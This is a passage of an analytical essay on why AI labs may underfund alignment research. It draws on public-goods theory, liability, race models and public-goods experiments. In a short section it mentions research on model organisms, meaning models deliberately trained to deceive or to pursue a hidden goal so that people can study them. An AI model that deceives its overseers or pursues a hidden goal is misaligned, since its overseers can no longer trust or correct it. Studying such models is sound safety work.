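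Frontier labs account for a small part of that growth. Google DeepMind's researchers wrote or co-wrote 107 safety papers, OpenAI's 74 and Anthropic's 51. Together these make up about a tenth of the total, or less if some papers involved more than one of the labs. The real number is probably higher, because the search for affiliations could miss some papers. The dataset also leaves out preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, where labs put much of their safety research, so it is a better guide to how far the subject has spread among academics than to what labs contribute.

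*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) compared five large AI companies with six American universities and found a higher share: 1,178 of 9,439 papers on generative AI, or about 12 percent, were on safety and reliability. Most of the difference comes from definitions. The study included reliability, which the conference dataset put in another category, and it covered only generative AI, where most current safety research is done. It also found that the companies were increasingly focusing on alignment and pre-release testing, and paying less attention to problems that appear once people use a product. As with the count of labs' websites, including unpublished capabilities research would lower the companies' safety share.

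### What labs leave alone

The kind of safety research that labs choose may be more revealing than the amount. In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them into nine approaches. Because labs might also be doing work that they did not publish, the institute considered whether each approach would bring them a better reputation, an easier time with regulators, or a more useful product.

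Three areas had few papers or none, and the institute did not expect labs to gain a much stronger reason to work on them:

- Model organisms of misalignment are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw, such as a habit of deceiving people, so that they can study it.
- Multi-agent safety deals with the dangers that arise when many AI systems interact.
- Safety by design means building systems in ways that make their safety possible to guarantee, instead of correcting them after training.

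The institute concluded that progress in these areas might be slow without governments, philanthropists or academics.

The forecast has proved only partly right. Labs did take up model organisms. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic described how it had trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and how four teams had tried to discover it. Such models are a convenient way for labs to test their own safety checks, so labs may have had more reason to build them than the institute foresaw. The conference dataset contains only five papers on model organisms, but it gave each paper a single topic, so others may be among its 34 on scheming and deception.

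Multi-agent safety is still a small subject, accounting for 45 of the 2,328 safety papers by all authors. This is surprising because labs now run large teams of AI agents, although they may keep some of what they learn internal. Safety by design has no category of its own in the dataset, so its progress is hard to judge.

### Why a low share does not prove free-riding

A lab with a share of 6 percent may be free-riding, but it may also have run out of promising experiments, have managers who think the danger is small, or care little about harm to outsiders. In the last two cases, it would spend no more if its rivals stopped publishing. It also isn't obvious what share would be high enough, since that depends on how much the next experiment would reduce the risk, and for whom.

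Shares can also be misleading when budgets grow quickly. If a lab triples its research computing while safety's share falls from 10 to 6 percent, its safety researchers still have 80 percent more computing power than before. A lab with a high share can also still be free-riding. It might spend heavily on making its chatbot polite and reliable, which pays for itself, and leave research on deception or on interacting agents to others.

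Evidence of free-riding would have to show that a lab cuts its own alignment research, or declines to start it, when a rival publishes more. Testing for this would require safety budgets from several labs over several years, all defined the same way. Anthropic's figure covers a single week, and OpenAI's is a leaked estimate for a team that no longer exists.

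## Why would a lab fund less alignment research than society needs?

Even without good budget figures, economic theory gives two reasons to expect labs to spend too little on alignment research. One is the knowledge spillover, the benefit rivals get from a lab's research without paying for it. The other is the catastrophe externality, the part of the expected loss from an AI disaster that falls on people outside the lab that causes it.

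A lab gets less than the full value of its alignment research because rivals can copy the work (a spillover) and because others bear some of the damage its models do (an externality). These problems have different remedies. Secrecy stops the spillover but doesn't reduce the externality. Making a lab pay for the damage its own models do reduces the externality, but rivals can still copy its work.

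### Research that rivals can use

The American economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow developed the theory of research spillovers around 1960. Nelson's 1959 article dealt with basic research. Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) treated all invention as the production of information and gave three reasons why companies would do too little of it: the results are uncertain, a company can keep only part of their value, and information costs the same to produce however many people use it.

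Uncertainty is probably the least important reason for frontier labs to underinvest, because a large company can spread its risk across many small projects. Capturing the value of the research is harder, since others can learn some of it from the lab's products and former employees. Selling the knowledge is also difficult, because a buyer can't judge its worth until he has seen it, and by then he no longer needs to pay for it. For example, a lab that offered a rival a way to catch deceptive models would have to describe the method well enough to show that it worked, and the rival might then be able to use it without buying it.

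A company that solves these problems creates another. Once a result exists, society gains most if everyone who can use it gets it free, but giving it away doesn't pay for the research. Arrow concluded that the more successfully a company captures the value of an invention, the less other people use it. When other labs make less use of alignment research, more of their systems are unsafe.

Arrow expected the shortage to be worst in basic research, whose results mainly feed into further research. Suppose tests show that a metal resists heat. The inventor could in principle charge everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance. But the discovery may also prompt someone else to test related metals, and no one could work out, under any patent law, what that person owes.

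*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* applies this reasoning to AI safety. It predicts a shortage of exploratory research, such as the search for ways to build systems that are safe by design, because the costs come early and much of the benefit goes to others. It does not predict a shortage of marginal improvements to known techniques, such as companies' extensive refinements of learning from human feedback. Several branches of the field are only a few years old, so much exploratory work remains.

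In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), Nelson stood by most of his original article but thought it simplistic to explain universities' basic research only as a response to market failure. Scientific communities also have their own traditions and ways of working. Similarly, some researchers at AI labs would work on alignment even if it weren't profitable. A theory that treats labs as profit-seeking companies may therefore underestimate how much alignment research they do, though managers who care about profit still decide how many chips those researchers get.

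### Harm that falls on other people

Markets underfund alignment research for much the same reasons that they underfund research on cleaner technology, which *A Tale of Two Market Failures* (Jaffe, Newell and Stavins, 2004) called "doubly underprovided by markets". A factory doesn't pay for the damage its smoke does to the neighbours (an externality), so it has little reason to want a filter. If it invents one anyway, its competitors share the benefit. For an AI lab, the externality is the danger its AI poses to others, and competitors share the benefit of its alignment research.

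A pollution tax helps with both problems up to a point, since a company that has to pay for its smoke will look for cheaper ways to reduce it. Jaffe and colleagues doubted that a tax would be enough, because the inventor still loses part of an invention's value to competitors. They also found it hard to see how markets would supply the technology needed against a climate catastrophe, even if policy put the right price on emissions, because the returns are too uncertain.

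But an industry could also end up doing too much research, because a company can use research to take profits from its competitors, which benefits the company but not society. Jaffe and colleagues cited evidence that spillovers outweigh this effect, although the evidence predates modern AI. In AI, the effect probably does raise research spending, but mostly on research that wins customers, since a method whose only use is to prevent a rare disaster takes no business from competitors.

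The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that private companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread thinly, comes late or is difficult to trace, because they escape much of its cost. Someone whose face appears in a fake sexual image, for example, suffers psychological and social harm that costs the developer nothing. Competition between labs adds to the problem. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence on how well these work over time.

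A survey cited in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* gives some evidence that catastrophic risks are the most neglected. About 70 percent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to be given more or much more priority. That total stayed about the same when the question's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, but fewer people chose "much more". The difference might only reflect the wording, and the survey did not ask what labs were spending.

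### A project that no lab will pay for

A made-up case shows how the two failures combine. Five labs compete, and one of them could develop a safety method for $100 million. The method is worth $40 million in extra business to each lab that adopts it, and each adoption cuts $1 billion from the expected loss from a disaster caused by that lab's model. Each lab bears 1 percent of the loss from any lab's disaster, so each adoption saves the inventor $10 million. But each rival that adopts the method costs the inventor $30 million in profit, because the rival's improved product takes some of the inventor's customers.

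| What the inventor does | Return before the $100 million cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the method secret | 40 + 10 = $50 million | Loses $50 million |
| Gives it to all four rivals | 50 + 4 × (10 − 30) = −$30 million | Loses $130 million |
| Licenses it to all four for $40 million each | 50 + 4 × (40 + 10 − 30) = $130 million | Gains $30 million |

Even if only the inventor used the method, spending $100 million on it would save society $1 billion in expected losses. Yet the lab won't pay for it, because 99 percent of those losses would have fallen on other people. Spillover can't be the reason, since a secret method has none. If the lab had to bear 6 percent of the loss from its own model, the secret project would break even.

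If a lab's method leaks to all four rivals, the effect is the same as if the lab had given it away. The lab would be $30 million worse off than without the method, even if the research had cost nothing, so a lab that expects a leak has a reason not to do the research.

Licensing solves the lab's problem in this example, because each sale brings in $40 million and costs the lab a net $20 million. Rivals should be willing to pay the $40 million, since each would gain $40 million in business and avoid $10 million of its own expected losses. If all five labs use the method, the averted loss rises to $5 billion.

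But the margin is small. At $40 million a licence, the inventor has to sell to at least three of the four rivals to cover its costs. If all four buy, the price can fall no lower than $32.5 million. Rivals might refuse to buy until they have seen the method and then use it without paying, which is Arrow's problem again. Patents do not protect most alignment methods well. The labs could also split the cost, but each would have to trust the others to pay.

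### What liability would change

Suppose instead that a court could make each lab pay for all the harm its own model caused. The secret project would then bring the inventor $40 million in business and save it $1 billion in expected damages, for a total return of $1.04 billion. The lab would fund the project without any help from its rivals.

Under full liability, the lab that invented the method would still have no reason to give it away. A rival that caused a disaster would have to compensate everyone, including the inventor, so the inventor would no longer save $10 million when a rival became safer. It would only lose $30 million in profit by sharing the method. Full liability therefore removes one motive for making other labs' systems safer.

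Liability does create a much better market for licences. Each rival now faces $1 billion in expected damages and would pay up to $1.04 billion for the method. The inventor would gain from selling at any price above $30 million. Liability could therefore spread the method widely, if the labs could agree on a price and the buyers could judge what they were getting.

Real liability would fall well short of this. Bengio and colleagues noted that harm can be difficult to trace to a particular design choice, and that the developer shares responsibility with the companies that build on its model and the people who use it. A company also can't pay more than it owns. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* lists this problem, known in law as judgment-proofness, among the reasons companies take too little care.

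Even full liability may not make the method worth funding, because a lab can't pay more in damages than it is worth. Suppose the $1 billion comes from cutting the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. A lab worth $50 billion could pay only a twentieth of the damages, so full liability would make the method worth $50 million to it. Adding the $40 million in business brings the total to $90 million, still $10 million less than the method costs. A court could recover an even smaller share of the damages from the lab if the disaster were worse.

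### When a lab would share for free

A simple rule tells whether the inventor would give a finished method to a rival. Let *L* be the expected loss that the rival's adoption averts, *s* the share of that loss that the inventor would have borne, and *d* the profit that the inventor loses when the rival adopts. Giving the method away changes the inventor's position by *sL* − *d*, so a lab that cares only about profit shares freely only if

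*sL* > *d*

In the example, *sL* is $10 million and *d* is $30 million, so the lab keeps the method to itself. If each rival's adoption averted $4 billion instead of $1 billion, the lab's share would be $40 million, and it would gain a net $10 million per rival. Sharing with all four rivals would bring the project's total return to $120 million, enough to pay for the research.

A more serious shared danger therefore weakens the lab's motive to hoard, even when the danger isn't great enough for the lab to give anything away. If the lab sells licences, the lowest fee it can accept is *d* − *sL*, which is $20 million in the example. Without the shared danger, it would be $30 million.

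A lab may also be willing to share methods it already has but unwilling to fund new ones. If adoption averted $3.3 billion in losses, the inventor would gain $3 million from each rival that used the method, so sharing would be worthwhile. But the whole project would return only $85 million, too little for the lab to have started it.

The rule supports the view that labs gain little by hoarding research that only helps prevent catastrophes. For such research *d* is zero, so a lab that bears even a small share of the danger has reason enough to publish it. If a method also makes a model much more useful, *d* may be large.

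Labs can also disagree about *L*. A company whose managers think a catastrophe is very unlikely will see little benefit in making its rivals safer, so it will withhold methods that a more worried company would release.

### How much would society pay?

The example assumes that the research is worth far more than it costs. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much spending the danger would justify if the people at risk decided together. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than American GDP per person, about $85,000.

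For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, as people cut back on economic activity to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Jones used this example to show that people accept large costs to avoid risks of this size, though he didn't think the amount had been ideal.

In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction from AI. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of *T* years. If the person spends *x*, the risk is

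*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀*e*^(−*αx*)

where *δ*₀ is the risk with no spending, *φ* is the part of it that money can remove, and *α* measures how quickly money removes it. Spending should rise until the last dollar brings as much benefit in expected years of life as it would have brought in consumption.

The baseline case has a 1 percent risk over ten years, half of which money can remove. Spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. The calculation also takes AI development as given and places no value on future generations. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

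| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The initial risk is 0.5 percent | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including initial risks from zero to 2 percent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. In about a third of the runs, it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. In 65 percent of the runs, the best amount was at least 1 percent of GDP.

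These numbers depend heavily on how much a given amount of spending reduces risk, and Jones assumed a range of values for this rather than measuring it. The spending would also cover protection against people who use AI to design a virus, so only part of it would go to alignment research. One percent of American GDP is roughly $300 billion a year, and alignment research could hardly absorb that much quickly. There is a stronger case for spending more than labs do now than for spending any particular amount.

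The model also helps to explain why a lab would choose so differently from society. Spending nothing is best when

*ξ* × *T* × *W* < 1

where *ξ* is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate and *W* is what people would pay to remove all of it, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, this comes to 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. Someone who paid the full cost but counted only 1 percent of the benefit would get 0.03 and spend nothing. Jones ended by noting the "huge externalities" of what AI labs do, and asked whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

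### Two models of the race

Two of the most recent models of competition between labs explain how fast labs develop AI, not how much they spend on safety.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three labs that each choose how much of their computing power to use for capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain, so each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. The paper calls this the hazard externality. It is narrower than the catastrophe externality because it covers losses to other labs but not to the public. Labs also hurry because each wants to win the market first.

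The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This period lasts 18 months if labs race. It would last 69 months if a common rule held all of them to the same pace, chosen to serve their joint interest. In the scenario where racing carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, the common rule lowers that chance to 4.1 percent.

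The hazard externality's share of this gap depends on which cause is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest for the market accounts for 65 percent of the gap and the externality for 35 percent. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the externality accounts for 56 percent. The contest's share partly results from how the paper set up its model, because it chose the contest's strength to make the labs choose the racing speed it had already assumed. The probabilities come from a scenario and are not forecasts.

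In the main analysis, each lab must use exactly 5 percent of its computing power for safety research. One variation raises the figure to 25 percent for every lab, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent. Five times the computing power speeds up learning about safety by only about 60 percent, because the model assumes that half of this learning needs no dedicated computing power and the other half grows with the square root of the amount used. Nobody knows whether real alignment research has such weak returns.

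Treating safety effort as fixed also limits what the paper can conclude about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but includes no penalties or limits on speed. In the model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much by going faster. The audits could reduce the danger if they led labs to do more safety work, but the model can't predict whether they would.

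*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two competing firms, with safety knowledge growing at a fixed rate whatever they do. When the danger is low, the firms always race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can keep to a safe pace by pausing whenever they get too far ahead of safety knowledge. At levels in between, either racing or holding back can last. Holding back is harder if the firms can temporarily hide new capabilities from each other, and would be easier if they took the public's losses into account.

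Faster safety progress also makes restraint easier to sustain. It is profitable too, because firms that keep pace with safety knowledge can improve their products sooner without added risk. Each firm would therefore have a reason to fund alignment research, but also to hope that the other funds it first. The model leaves out the decision to fund research, so it can't explain which firm would pay for it.

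## Do more labs mean more free-riding?

The best-known account of how group size affects contributions to a shared good is Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which concluded that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". Olson argued that people with a common interest often fail to act on it because each member bears the full burden of contributing but gets only a small part of the benefit. In a large group, one member's contribution also makes little visible difference, so each is more tempted to leave the work to others.

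This conclusion combines two claims. A larger group may fall further short of the amount that would be best for it, and it may also provide less in total. The first can be true without the second. If ten members give 10 each and a hundred members give 2 each, the larger group gives less per head but twice as much in total. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, noted that economists generally agree that individuals contribute less in larger groups but disagree about the total.

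Olson's critics argued that larger groups provide less of a good only if their members have to divide it. Labs can all use the same alignment method, but they have to divide the customers it attracts. If safer AI brings the industry a fixed amount of extra business, each lab's share of it shrinks as more labs enter.

Esteban and Ray found that larger groups can do better even when members divide the prize, provided that each member's costs rise steeply enough as it does more. Many members can then each do a little at low cost. This advantage is smaller in AI because labs hire from the same small pool of researchers and buy the same scarce chips, so one lab's expansion can raise costs for the others.

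Olson also allowed an exception for a member that gains more from the good than the whole good costs. That member will pay for it alone, however many others benefit. In the earlier example of a $10 million project worth $6 million to each of five labs, no lab gains enough to do this. If the project were worth $12 million to one of them, that lab would pay for it and come out $2 million ahead, even if five more labs used the results for free.

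Even if no member of a group gains enough from a public good to pay for it alone, a few members together may, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out. Two labs that split the $10 million cost would each pay $5 million for research worth $6 million to them. But each would rather some other pair paid, so the two have a free-rider problem of their own.

### The voluntary contribution model

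Economists often use the voluntary contribution model to find out what happens to the total contribution. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) gave the model its standard form, in which each party divides its budget between private use and a shared good, taking the others' contributions as given. Under weak assumptions, the model has exactly one equilibrium.

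Suppose that each lab has a budget *w* and spends *g* of it on alignment research that every lab can use. The rest goes on private purposes, such as making its products more capable. If *G* is the total research by all labs, each lab wants to make

(1 − *a*)·ln(*w* − *g*) + *a*·ln(*G*)

as large as possible. The number *a*, between 0 and 1, measures how much the lab cares about alignment research compared with everything else. The logarithms mean that each extra dollar for either purpose is worth less than the one before. A lab with no rivals would spend the fraction *a* of its budget on research.

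At the best choice, the last dollar is worth the same in both uses:

(1 − *a*)/(*w* − *g*) = *a*/*G*

With *N* identical labs, *G* = *Ng*, and solving for *g* gives each lab's research:

*g* = *aw*/(*N*(1 − *a*) + *a*)

If the labs instead chose together, each would spend *aw*, the same fraction of its budget as a lab on its own.

The table shows the results for *a* = 0.1. In the first case, each lab has its own budget of 100. In the second, the labs split an industry total of 100 equally.

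| Number of labs | Total research, 100 per lab | Best total for the labs | Total research, 100 split equally | Best total for the labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10.5 | 20 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 5 | 10.9 | 50 | 2.2 | 10 |
| 10 | 11.0 | 100 | 1.1 | 10 |

Free-riding gets worse as the number of labs grows, whether they split a fixed budget or each bring their own money. Five labs do 22 percent of the research that would be best for them jointly, and ten labs do 11 percent. Total research falls when the labs split a fixed budget, but rises slightly when each brings its own money, though it can never pass 11.1.

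It rises so little because labs cut back when others do more. A lab's best choice, as long as it isn't negative, is

*g* = *aw* − (1 − *a*) × (research by the other labs)

When *a* = 0.1, a lab spends 90 cents less on its own research for each extra dollar its rivals spend. An outside research grant can displace the labs' own spending in the same way.

### What a new lab brings with it

Whether more labs means less alignment research therefore depends mostly on where a new lab's money comes from. In this model, a new lab lowers the total when it takes resources that existing labs would have used, but never when it brings only new money, even if it does no alignment research itself.

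Real entrants probably do some of both. Suppose a sixth lab starts with a budget of 50, and each of the first five loses 10 because some of its investors and chips went to the newcomer. The newcomer does no alignment research. The other five have 90 each, and their total alignment research falls from 10.9 to 9.8. If the sixth lab had got its 50 elsewhere, the total would have stayed at 10.9.

Anthropic's history has elements of both cases. Its founders took scarce skills out of OpenAI, but the company then raised a lot of money, and probably not all of it would otherwise have gone to OpenAI or Google. The supply of advanced chips grows more slowly than investors' willingness to fund labs, so new labs probably compete with old ones more for computing power than for money.

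If secrecy kept every lab from using another's results, each of the model's five labs would spend 10, for an industry total of 50. But each lab would have only its own 10 to use, slightly less than the 10.9 it can use when all results are public and each lab spends 2.2. So in this model, free-riding makes labs spend far less than they would under secrecy, but leaves none of them worse protected. It does leave them with much less research than they could all have had by cooperating.

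A lab's budget share cannot show how much free-riding there is. Anthropic's estimate that safety work took 6 percent of its research computing would fit a lab that has *a* = 0.06 and ignores what its rivals do. It would also fit one of five identical free-riding labs with *a* = 0.24, which would all be better off if each devoted 24 percent to safety.

The model treats every dollar of research as equally useful to every lab, and it leaves out any business a lab loses when rivals become safer. The "best" total is the best only for the labs, and the public would want more research.

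### When some labs care more or have more money

Real labs differ, and in the model small differences can shift all the spending onto one lab. Suppose again that five labs have budgets of 100, but one has *a* = 0.2 and the others have *a* = 0.1. The first lab spends 20. Each of the others would have spent 10 on its own, but spends nothing because it can already use the first lab's 20. The total is nearly twice what five labs with *a* = 0.1 would provide.

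Differences in size have a similar effect. If one lab has a budget of 300 and four have 50 each, all with *a* = 0.1, the large lab spends 30 and the small ones nothing, a pattern Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The industry has the same total budget of 500 and the same number of labs as before, but does almost three times as much research. How unevenly the money is spread can therefore matter more than how many labs there are.

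Small shifts of money between contributors, however, don't change total research. If one of five equal labs loses 2 from its budget and another gains 2, the first cuts its research by 2, the second adds 2, and the total is still 10.9. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, explain that this holds for a wide range of preferences, provided that everyone involved contributes both before and after the change. A lab that spends 2.2 on research can't cut it by 5, so a shift of 5 would make it a noncontributor and change the total.

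*Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) showed that, in the model, the fraction of people who contribute shrinks towards zero as the economy grows, so almost everyone free-rides. If people differ only in income, only the richest end up giving. Andreoni saw this as a reason to doubt the model, because a great many people give to charity. He concluded that they must have motives besides wanting the good to exist.

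Something similar seems true of AI. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have very different budgets, yet all three publish a fair amount of safety research. If they valued only the shared results, the model would imply a more lopsided division of the work. They probably also get something from the research that free-riders don't, such as better products or a better reputation, and the spending motivated by those benefits shouldn't shrink just because another lab enters.

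### Discovering a method and applying it

In the cases so far, every lab's research adds to the total. The number of labs has a different effect when only the best contribution counts (best shot) or only the worst one does (weakest link), two rules that Varian applied to computer systems.

Discovering a method is often a best-shot problem, because once one lab has found and published it, no other lab needs to. Suppose a method costs $10 million to develop and is worth $20 million to each lab. Every lab meets Olson's condition for paying alone, but each would gain $10 million more if another lab paid instead.

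If the labs can't agree on who should do the research, each may end up guessing what the others will do. In that case, adding labs that could each afford the research makes it less likely that anyone will do it. In equilibrium, each lab is indifferent between paying and waiting. If that requires an even chance that at least one other lab will pay, then with two labs, each pays with probability 50 percent, and there is a 25 percent chance that nobody does. With five labs, each pays with probability 16 percent, and the chance that nobody does is 42 percent.

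That result depends on the labs being alike and unable to coordinate. If one lab clearly cares most or has the best team, the others can expect it to do the research, and the number of labs waiting makes no difference. When nobody knows which approach will succeed, it helps to have several labs trying. If five labs pursue different ideas and each has a 20 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67 percent.

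Applying a method is closer to the weakest-link case, because one lab that deploys a dangerous model can harm everyone. In the voluntary contribution model with a weakest-link rule, five identical labs with budgets of 100 can each settle on contributing 10, which is best for them jointly, but they can also get stuck at a lower level. The same is true with two labs or ten.

More labs are still a problem because each one makes it more likely that at least one is badly run. If every lab has an independent 10 percent chance of being badly run, the chance that at least one is badly run is 41 percent with five labs and 65 percent with ten. This can happen without any free-riding, since a lab may be badly run because it is short of money or because its managers don't believe in the danger. Funding research does little about this unless it also makes safety methods cheaper or easier to apply. The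 figures overstate the risk if badly run labs tend to have models too weak to do much damage.

### Experiments with groups of 2 to 100

Economists have tested the effect of group size with a game. Each player receives some tokens and decides how many to keep and how many to put into a group account. A kept token pays only its owner, while a token in the group account pays every member a smaller amount, including the player who gave it. If that amount is 0.3 of what a kept token pays, economists call the return 0.3.

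A player who cares only about money should give nothing if the return is below 1. The group does best if everyone gives everything, as long as the return times the number of players is more than 1. The $10 million research project worth $6 million to each of five labs has the same structure, with a return of 0.6.

Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, compared groups of 4 and 10 at returns of 0.3 and 0.75. They found that players gave much more at the higher return, but found no sign that larger groups gave less when the return stayed the same. At a return of 0.3, groups of 10 gave more than twice the share of their tokens that groups of 4 gave.

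One objection was that ten people are still a small group. *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) therefore reported 87 new experiments with 1,908 economics students in groups of up to 100. Most of the students played over several weeks for extra course credit instead of cash. At a return of 0.3, groups of 40 and 100 gave more than groups of 4 and 10. At 0.75, size made no clear difference. The averages count students who missed a round as giving nothing. In the later rounds, more than a third of the students in the groups of 100 were absent, so those who took part gave considerably more than the average.

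*Cooperation in Small Groups* (Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton, 2013) tested group sizes closer to the number of frontier labs. In the experiment, 364 students at the University of Nottingham played ten rounds in fixed groups of two, three, four or eight. At the low return, groups of eight again gave more than groups of four. At the high return, the pairs gave the most and the groups of eight the least.

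The largest of these studies, *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* by Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues, tested Olson's argument where it should be strongest, in big groups whose members each gain almost nothing from their own contribution. The researchers linked laboratories at four German universities and had 5,160 people play for cash, with returns to each player as low as 0.02 per unit contributed.

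| Experiment | Return | Average share of tokens given, by group size |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac and Walker | 0.3 | 4 players: 13%; 10 players: 29% |
| | 0.75 | 4 players: 50%; 10 players: 46% |
| Isaac and colleagues | 0.3 | 4 players: 18%; 10: 26%; 40: 44%; 100: 40% |
| | 0.75 | 4 players: 43%; 10: 44%; 40: 39%; 100: 38% |
| Nosenzo and colleagues | 0.3 | 4 players: 11%; 8 players: 23% |
| | 0.75 | 2 players: 72%; 3: 55%; 4: 65%; 8: 49% |
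| Weimann and colleagues | 0.02 | 60 players: 11%; 100 players: 13% |
| | 0.04 | 30 players: 10%; 40: 16%; 60: 20%; 100: 23% |

Contributions don't simply decline with group size. Groups of 100 at a return of 0.04 gave 23 percent and groups of eight at a return of 0.25 gave 27 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Contributions are also well above the zero that the theory predicts for players who care only about money.

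Part of the explanation is that a contribution does more good in a larger group. At a return of 0.3, a token given in a group of four produces 1.2 tokens' worth of benefit, while in a group of 100 it produces 30. Players who care at all about the others therefore have a much stronger reason to give in the larger group. Weimann and colleagues suggested that giving depends on how obvious it is that everyone gains from cooperating. They measured this by the gap between the actual return and 1/*N*, the return at which the group breaks even. The gap is 0.01 both for 100 players at a return of 0.02 and for 20 players at 0.06, and the two kinds of group gave similar amounts, 13 and 12 percent.

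Larger groups gave less when the return to each member fell as the group grew. Isaac and Walker's groups of four gave 50 percent of their tokens at a return of 0.75, while their groups of ten gave 29 percent at a return of 0.3. In both cases, a token given was worth three tokens to the group. This resembles an industry in which a safety result brings a fixed amount of business and more labs have to share it. The experiments give good reason to expect more free-riding if each lab's return shrinks as labs enter, but little reason to expect it if the return stays the same.

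Nosenzo and colleagues' results for small groups are less encouraging. At the high return, players in groups of every size began by giving about three quarters of their tokens. Pairs kept giving that much until almost the end, while giving fell fastest in groups of eight. One possible reason is that many people cooperate only as long as everybody else does, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who doesn't. Groups of four did give somewhat more than groups of three, though that difference could easily be chance.

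### From students to AI labs

Some differences between anonymous students and a handful of companies that deal with one another for years should make cooperation easier for the companies. The labs know who the others are, and their managers can talk, which players in most of the cash experiments could not do. The students also knew when the game would end, and giving dropped sharply in the last round. When Isaac and colleagues ran longer games with groups of ten, giving declined more slowly. It fell from 58 to 7 percent of tokens over 40 rounds, but was still 19 percent at the end of a 60-round game. Labs have no fixed last round, but a lab may behave as though one were approaching if it expects the first company to build superintelligent AI to win the whole market.

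Other differences make cooperation harder for labs. After every round, Nosenzo and colleagues showed their players exactly what each member had given, so everyone could see who was free-riding. Labs don't know one another's safety budgets, and a company can describe ordinary product work as alignment research. Some students also give because they want to be fair or enjoy helping. Individual researchers at a lab may feel the same way, but the managers who allocate its chips also have to answer to investors.

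The most important difference is probably that the students were not rivals. A player who gave a token lost only its value, whereas a lab that gives away a useful method may also lose customers to the labs that adopt it. Experiments in which players act as competing firms are closer to the labs' situation. Nosenzo and colleagues review several, in which firms cooperate by keeping prices high or output low at the customers' expense. Pairs of firms often do so. In one study of markets with two to five firms, pairs produced less than the equilibrium predicted for firms that each pursue their own profit, while larger markets tended to produce more. There are already more than two frontier labs, so the encouraging results from groups of 40 and 100 students are a poor guide to how labs would behave.

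## Do more labs spread safety methods more widely?

Even if each lab contributes little to alignment research, each can end up with more of it than it could have funded alone. Every additional lab that uses a safety method adds to the benefit from the same research spending, and some methods improve with use. For example, a testing tool that ten labs run gets more bug reports than one that a single lab runs, and the labs can compare their results.

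Spence (1984), in *Cost Reduction, Competition, and Industry Performance*, modelled firms that do research to lower their production costs but can't stop some of it from reaching rivals. The same reasoning works for safety. Suppose that each of *N* labs spends *r* on alignment research and that a share *b* of each rival's research leaks. Each lab then has the use of

*r*(1 + *b*(*N* − 1))

With five labs and *b* = 0.5, each lab can draw on three times what it spends. If all five cut their spending by two thirds, each could still draw on as much as its original spending would have provided alone. The table gives the multiple for other cases.

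| Share of research that leaks | 2 labs | 5 labs | 10 labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 100% | 2 | 5 | 10 |

Leaks weaken each firm's reason to do research, but they also make progress cheaper for the industry. Which effect is larger depends on how far the firms cut back. In the voluntary contribution model, the five labs that would each spend 10 under complete secrecy spend 3.6 each if half of their research leaks. Counting what leaks from the other four, each lab can then use 10.7 worth of research, slightly more than under secrecy, because the 64 percent cut is just short of the two thirds that would cancel the gain from leaks.

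The formula assumes that the labs do different work. If all five run the same experiment, nobody learns anything new from a leak. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines the savings from avoiding such repetition in a model of two states racing to develop AI. The leader shares some discoveries, and in return the laggard gives up the most dangerous part of the race. Both can then learn as fast as if they had worked separately, at lower cost, and the laggard avoids repeating the leader's mistakes. Commercial labs have no such bargain, but a lab that publishes a failure can still save a rival from wasting months on the same mistake.

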